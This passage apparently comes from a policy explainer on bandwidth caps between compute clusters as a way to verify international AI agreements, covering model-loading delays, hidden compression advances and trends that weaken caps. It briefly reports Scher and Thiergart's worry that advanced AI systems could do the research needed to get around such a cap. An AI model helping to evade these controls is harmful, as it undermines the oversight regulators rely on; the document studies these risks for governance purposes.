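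A lower cap also slows model loading. At 5.4 Mbit/s, a copy of Llama stored at one byte per weight takes a week to load. The lower the cap, the more an agreement depends on a separate, supervised way to load models.

Regulators can also calculate a cap only from the methods they know about. A company that develops better compression has no reason to publish it if doing so would lower the cap, so the regulator would need to set the cap well below the calculated value or pay for its own research. In the running example, lowering the cap from 5.4 to 1 Mbit/s would raise the slowdown against 100-fold compression from 100 to about 540, which leaves a large margin for secret progress. Scher and Thiergart also worry that advanced AI systems could do the research needed to get around a cap. They suggest training these systems to refuse to help violate international agreements, but don't expect this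 to be reliable yet.

Some changes in AI development would weaken a bandwidth cap, whatever its value. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible future in which most of the cost of training goes into generating synthetic data, which is inference and needs little bandwidth. Lucid mentions systems made of many models that each fit in one rack, though it says no such system yet matches a single large model. Progress in algorithms could also make a dangerous model small enough to train inside one group. Slower links between groups wouldn't prevent that, so the remedy would be smaller groups with less memory.
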